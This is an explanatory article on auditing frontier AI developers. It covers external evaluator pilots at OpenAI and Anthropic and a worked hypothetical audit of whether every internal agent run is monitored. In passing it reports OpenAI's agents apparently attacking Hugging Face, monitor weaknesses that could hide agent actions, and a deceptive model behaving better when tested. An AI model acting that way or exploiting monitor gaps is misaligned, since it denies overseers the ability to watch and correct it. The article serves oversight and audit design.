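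The July and August pilot at OpenAI was much smaller. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In three weeks, the two found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company later told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

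On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic, one of them based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that this work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme.

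Publishing this finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. So letting METR publish the finding is only moderate evidence that Anthropic would allow a damaging one. The February risk report is a better test, because in it METR told readers that one of Anthropic's central safety arguments was inadequate.

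Developers used to have more control over outside evaluations. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their best internal models and non-public information, and each then approved what METR could disclose. METR assessed companies instead of single models and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals. That approach is worth keeping because it prevents a developer from avoiding scrutiny by delaying a release.

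### Government testers, laws and lawsuits

A government could choose the evaluators itself, but they would then need protection from politicians. The United States has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a recent request for officials at the centre, supposedly an independent division, to report informally to a White House office. This would give the White House an early look at findings that it may want to soften or use against a company it dislikes, though the request does not prove that anybody has altered a test result.

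The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert appointed by the Commission doesn't rely on the developer to invite them back. However, the developer holds most of the evidence about training, so the Commission has to know what to ask for.

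New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The reports will give officials specific incidents to investigate, but a developer first has to notice an incident and recognise that it counts. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

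Courts can also obtain evidence that a company would not volunteer. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A plaintiff can ask a judge to order the release of internal messages, which none of OpenAI's four assessors can read.

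Where the law sets no standard, an evaluator may have to judge a company by rules that the company wrote and can rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But an evaluator who checked only whether Anthropic was following its current policy could have reported full compliance in both January and March, although the company had given up its most demanding promise in between.

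## Designing an audit of a frontier AI developer

The evaluators who entered OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 had no agreed standard to follow, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had offered a detailed proposal that January. It described four grades of audit, from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection, and explained what each could and could not detect.

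A hypothetical frontier AI developer illustrates the differences. It tells the public that "all internal agent runs of our strongest model are monitored". An agent run is a single session of an agent's work. The monitor is a separate program, often another AI model, that reads what the agent does and flags any misbehavior.

### The dashboard demonstration

The company could invite journalists and evaluators to its control room, where a screen shows 400,000 agent runs since July, all marked green. An engineer tells an agent to delete a log file, and an alarm sounds four seconds later. The visitors have learned that the company has a monitor and that it works on at least one prepared example.

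The demonstration provides almost no evidence that all runs are monitored. The dashboard counts only the runs that reported to the monitor, so it would show 100% coverage even if nobody had connected another 20,000 runs. Any company with a working monitor could stage the same demonstration, however large the gap in its coverage, and the engineer might sincerely believe the figure on the screen.

### The four assurance levels

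Brundage and colleagues call their grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has to a model. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send the model questions and read its answers. *White-box* access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal calculations and its weights, the numbers set by training. *Gray-box* access lies between the two.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
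|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
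| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of physical sites | That nobody has found a completely new way round the checks |

An AAL-1 auditor could report that the invented company has a monitor and a policy of using it. An AAL-2 auditor could sample runs from the logs and confirm that the monitor had covered them. But Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-2 can miss long-running concealment and "shadow" systems that the company has never disclosed, and a shadow system would make the claim false. They expect the two lower levels to expose mistakes and carelessness more often than fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to give rival governments enough confidence to rely on each other's promises.

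"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, described AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. It estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-3 requires logs with cryptographic proof of their origin and a reliable account of what the company's chips have been doing, which is technically hard to compile. It also requires accredited auditors who will stay for years, somebody other than the company to pay them, and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors' work. For AAL-4, chips would have to produce proof of what software they were running, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering.

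Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if companies followed this advice. The levels would be useful even to readers who reject the recommendations, because a customer who knows an audit's level knows which questions the auditor did not answer.

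### Claims that can turn out false

An auditor cannot test the statement "we take monitoring seriously", because no finding would clearly contradict it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around safety claims that they can verify or falsify. A hypothetical company's claim that it monitors every run qualifies, since a single unmonitored run would refute it.

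Apollo has since applied the idea to monitoring. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) list six claims for evaluators to test. The first, that monitors cover all internal uses of the company's models, is nearly the same as the invented company's claim. Two others are that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a flaw that makes an agent misbehave could also make its monitor overlook the misbehaviour.

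Keeping these claims separate helps show whether a company has to connect a department that its excellent monitor misses or replace a poor monitor that covers every run with a better one. monika_j and Hobbhahn leave out containment, such as sealed test environments, so a company might satisfy their claims and still be unable to stop an agent it had caught.

Some safety claims are much easier to refute than to support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that developers must be able to claim that their models never attempted subversion during internal use. One recorded attempt would disprove the claim, but finding none supports it only if the search was thorough and the records were complete.

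Developers also have a reason to offer claims they already know will pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to judge companies against regulations and good industry practice as well as the companies' own statements. A sensible division of work would let the company propose claims and the auditor add others or reject any that are too vague.

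### Defining a failure

The invented company's claim is still vague enough that the company could reinterpret it after a bad result, so the auditor should settle the meaning of each term before looking at any data.

| Term | Convenient reading | Definition for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Started by an employee | Started by an employee, a contractor, training software or another agent |
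| Agent run | A task submitted through the official agent tool | Any session in which the model can act through software |
| Strongest model | The strongest model on sale | The strongest model the company has trained, including earlier saved versions |
| Monitored | The monitor was switched on | The monitor received every action within five minutes and could alert someone able to stop the run |

A run counts as a failure if the monitor missed any action or received one late. Partial gaps have to count because METR and Redwood found a weakness of this kind at OpenAI.

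Under this definition, a brief network fault could make the claim false, so the company may reasonably prefer to promise that it monitors 99.9% of runs and investigates the rest. That claim would be more honest and still testable, though the auditor would have to estimate a percentage instead of looking for one counterexample.

### Finding runs that are missing from the log

An agent run that is not connected to the monitor does not appear in the monitor's log, so an auditor who samples only from that log will never find it. The IAEA faced the same problem of completeness in South Africa, and a similar balance can help here. The company's servers count the tokens each model processes, and known agent runs or other known activity should account for all the tokens used internally.

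| Internal use of the strongest model, July to September | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Total counted by the servers | 840 billion |
| Agent runs in the monitor's log (400,000 runs, averaging 2 million tokens) | 800 billion |
| Ordinary conversations between staff and the model | 34 billion |
| Unexplained | 6 billion |

The unexplained tokens are less than 1% of the total but would be enough for 3,000 average agent runs. The auditor would trace them to the accounts that used them. If they came from a debugging tool that bypasses the monitor, the claim is false, and the auditor can show this without a sample. The auditor should also read some of the supposed chats, since relabelling an agent run as a chat would be an easy way to hide it.

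The company also controls the server counts, so it could alter both sets of records if it were determined to cheat. A cloud provider's bill or a data centre's electricity meter is harder to falsify but much less precise. If the auditor can infer token use from such records only to within 5%, the margin of error is 42 billion tokens, enough to hide 21,000 runs.

Brundage and colleagues call the full tracking of computing power *compute accounting*. They expect that auditors at the lower assurance levels will have to trust the company's figures. A rough balance of computing power is still worth making at AAL-2, because it can expose a tool that an honest company has forgotten and because a dishonest company would have to keep several teams' records consistent.

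### Drawing the sample

A script can match the identification numbers in the server records against those in the monitor's log for all 400,000 runs. It takes a person much longer to reconstruct what one agent did and check that the monitor received every action, so the auditor should do this for a random sample of runs.

The auditor should draw the sample of runs from the server records, and only after the company has fixed the list. Otherwise, the company could fill in missing monitoring records for the runs the auditor picked. As a safeguard, the company can hand over a *fingerprint* of the list and its monitoring records before the draw. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code.

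If a share *p* of the runs is unmonitored, the chance that one random run was monitored is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent random runs were all monitored is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, this has to be no more than 5%, so the auditor needs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small values of *p*, the answer is close to 3 ÷ *p*.

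| Share unmonitored | Failures among 400,000 runs | Random runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 40 | 29,956 |

The formula does not include the total number of runs, so a sample of 299 works about as well for 40 million runs as for 400,000. When the sample is a large share of all runs, as in the last row, the formula slightly overstates the sample size needed.

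If none of the 299 sampled runs was unmonitored, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of all runs were, but weak evidence that none were. If the invented company had 700 unmonitored runs among its 400,000, about the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, a sample of 299 would have only about a 41% chance of including at least one. The auditor would need to sample 1,711 runs for a 95% chance.

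Failures may also be concentrated in one place. Suppose a small research team accounts for 2,000 of the runs and has never connected them to the monitor. A random sample of 299 runs would include none of the team's runs about 22% of the time. If the auditor also takes a few runs from every team and every tool that can start an agent, the first run checked from this team will reveal the problem.

### Gaming the sample

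A company that reports a percentage has other ways to mislead an auditor. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated an auditee that reports a figure 12 times, representing six years of half-yearly reports. The auditor compares some of these figures with the true value. To allow for chance variation, the auditor objects only if the gap is larger than a margin of error:

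margin = 1.96 × √(reported share × (1 − reported share) ÷ sample size)

At a reported share of 50%, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 9.8 points for a sample of 100. An auditor would therefore catch a 5-point misreport based on the larger sample but accept one based on the smaller sample.

In the simulations, an auditee that shrank its sample to 100 escaped detection under all three fixed audit schedules. Adding audits after a suspicious gap did not help, because the margin stayed as wide. A rule rejecting samples below 500 caught the auditee at the first audit, but it would also reject an honest report about a small group.

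The invented company could use the same trick. Suppose it reports that it monitors 99% of runs when the true figure is 97.5%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. With a sample of 1,000 runs, the margin of error is 0.6 points, so the auditor objects. With a sample of 100, the margin is almost 2 points, so the report passes. The auditor can prevent this by choosing both the runs and how many to sample.

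Burnat and Davidson also simulated an auditee that knew the audit dates, reported honestly on those dates and cheated on the others. The auditor never caught it. When the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them secret, as in the PIP example, both of the simple cheating strategies that Burnat and Davidson tried failed in every simulation.

The simulations use numbers chosen to bring out these weaknesses, so the results are not estimates of how often companies cheat. The simulated auditee gains nothing from cheating and faces no penalty when caught. The simulated auditor also knows the true value, which a real auditor has to measure and may get wrong. The simulations are most useful for testing a proposed audit rule before applying it to a company.

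### Confirming which model is in use

The company might give the auditor one version of the model and use another internally. This can happen by accident, because developers often update models and their settings, and a test result can become outdated without anyone noticing.

The auditor can compare the fingerprint of the model file it tested with the fingerprint of the file on a randomly chosen server. A match is strong evidence that the files are identical, provided that the auditor runs the calculation or watches it, because a number read out by an employee could be from last month. A mismatch is harder to interpret because a harmless change, such as compressing the file, also alters the fingerprint. The comparison should also cover the model's standing instructions, tools and safety filters, because changing any of these can change what an agent does.

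If the auditor cannot access the servers, it can send the same questions to both versions and compare how often each gives particular answers. Brundage and colleagues include such *statistical signatures* among the methods for AAL-2. This comparison should detect whether the company has substituted a very different model, but it could miss a small change that affects behaviour only in rare situations.

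Attested hardware would provide better evidence. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a record of the software it has loaded, and the auditor checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer. To fake the record, the company would have to extract the secret key or tamper with the chip. Brundage and colleagues place this method at AAL-4, alongside destructive tests for tampering.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use.

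### Earlier versions and staff

The definition of "strongest model" includes checkpoints saved during training, when software can start huge numbers of short agent runs without an employee launching each one. The auditor should sample these runs separately. If 40 million of them were pooled with the 400,000 other runs, a sample of 2,995 would contain only about 30 of the other runs.

Some routes around the monitor may leave no useful records, so the auditor also needs to talk to staff. It could choose engineers at random from everyone with permission to run the model, rather than accept a list from the company, as Apollo has to in its pilot at OpenAI. It might ask each of them how they would start an agent if the monitor broke down an hour before a deadline, since people may be more willing to describe a shortcut than to admit using it.

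The auditor can then try those shortcuts from an ordinary employee's account, without warning the monitoring team. If an agent starts and the monitor receives nothing, the auditor has found a failure. The auditor could also have some agents attempt harmless but forbidden actions and count the resulting alarms. That would test how well the monitor detects misbehaviour in the runs it covers.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for employees who want to report a problem. At AAL-4, they would reward people who disclose computing power the company has not accounted for. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, an auditor who could not interview the infrastructure team should not report that the claim has passed.

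### When the finding expires

The auditor's published finding on the invented company might read:

"We examined 2,995 randomly chosen runs from July to September and found no failures. If 0.1% of runs had been unmonitored, we would have had a 95% chance of finding one. We could not explain 0.2% of internal use. This finding expires on 31 December, or earlier if the company changes the monitor, adds a new way to run the model or trains a stronger model."

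Brundage and colleagues warn that changes at a frontier developer can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should track settings that change from day to day. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators assess companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. These assessments would first cover three areas, including the monitoring of internal agents.

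A company could object that its systems change so often that any finding would be out of date before anyone read it. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new audit. For the monitoring claim, the most important changes are those that could let a run bypass the monitor. Software could repeat the token balance every day, and the auditor could return in person when the unexplained amount rises or the company makes one of the listed changes.

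Companies will also want time to repair a failure before the auditor publishes. A delay is reasonable when the details would help an attacker, but the report should still include the original failure. Otherwise, a company that left 3,000 runs unmonitored until the auditor arrived would look the same as one that had monitored every run.

### Security and trade secrets

Giving an auditor deep access could create another way for thieves to steal model weights, which are valuable, or records of agents' work, which may reveal unfinished research or weaknesses in the company's defences. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on secured company devices, that different auditors see different parts of the evidence, and that auditors be liable for leaks. They also want secure test environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the auditor's tests.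 OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The hypothetical audit needs less confidential information than its scope might suggest. The auditor needs run numbers, times, token counts and complete records of the sampled runs. The model's weights can stay with the company, because the auditor can watch the fingerprint calculation on the company's own machine. The auditor can read the agents' records on site and take away only the audit's conclusions.

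Token totals might help competitors work out how much computing power the company uses, so the auditor can instead publish the percentage of tokens that is unexplained. Separate teams, like METR's at Anthropic, would make an auditor less likely to carry ideas between rival clients, but they require more people. Privacy law or export controls may also prevent some auditors from seeing certain records. That is not the company's fault, but the auditor still has to say which part of the claim it could not check.

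### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at either of the top levels. Even the highest estimate is much less than what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation, but a smaller developer might find an AAL-2 audit expensive.

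For the monitoring claim, much of the time required depends on the sample size. At 20 minutes per run, 299 runs would take one person about 100 hours, and 2,995 would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a working year. An auditor could begin with the smaller sample and move to the larger one only if they found no failures in the first.

AI tools could read the records much faster, but Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these tools also need evaluation. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this introduced limitations and biases. People could recheck a random sample of the tools' work to estimate how often they miss something. Testing new capabilities can also be expensive. Running several agents on one hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits alone.

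Auditors may be harder to find than funding. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, reported that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the field lacked technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. The science of testing is also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that testing several interacting agents introduced even more variation, and called the situation "a mess".

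The monitoring claim avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns what happened between July and September, not how a model will behave in a new situation. Accountants and data specialists already know how to reconcile records and draw samples. They would need AI experts to find unusual routes around the monitor and to judge whether it had received an agent's complete actions, but those experts would not have to do the whole audit.

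Strict independence rules could shrink the pool of auditors further. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in their developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their income as a threat to their independence, a limit that would be hard to meet in an industry with so few clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. One option is a common fund like the one in the Gujarat trial.

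### Public and private auditors

A government agency could do the audit itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the accounts of listed companies. Public bodies tended to be more involved where accidents could be severe, claims were costly to verify, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

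Based on this comparison, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

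The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well the arrangements work. It assumes that a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the risks, and it describes its staffing estimates as rough. A government may struggle to hire hundreds of people whom AI companies could pay more. The White House's request for early reports from the federal testing centre suggests that officials also face political pressure.

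Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because they doubt that governments have enough expertise or can adapt quickly enough. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and government would have the final say on its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Both proposals give private firms a large role and keep the rules under public control. They differ mainly on who should do the most sensitive tests of the models.

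Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and a different body can do each part. For the monitoring claim, a public body could approve the definition of a failure, choose the audit firm and draw the random sample. The firm could reconcile the records and examine the runs. The public body could then repeat 50 of the firm's checks without telling it in advance which ones. If the firm had wrongly passed one run in ten, the repeat checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one error. At 20 minutes a run, they would take fewer than 20 hours, so even a small agency could do this.
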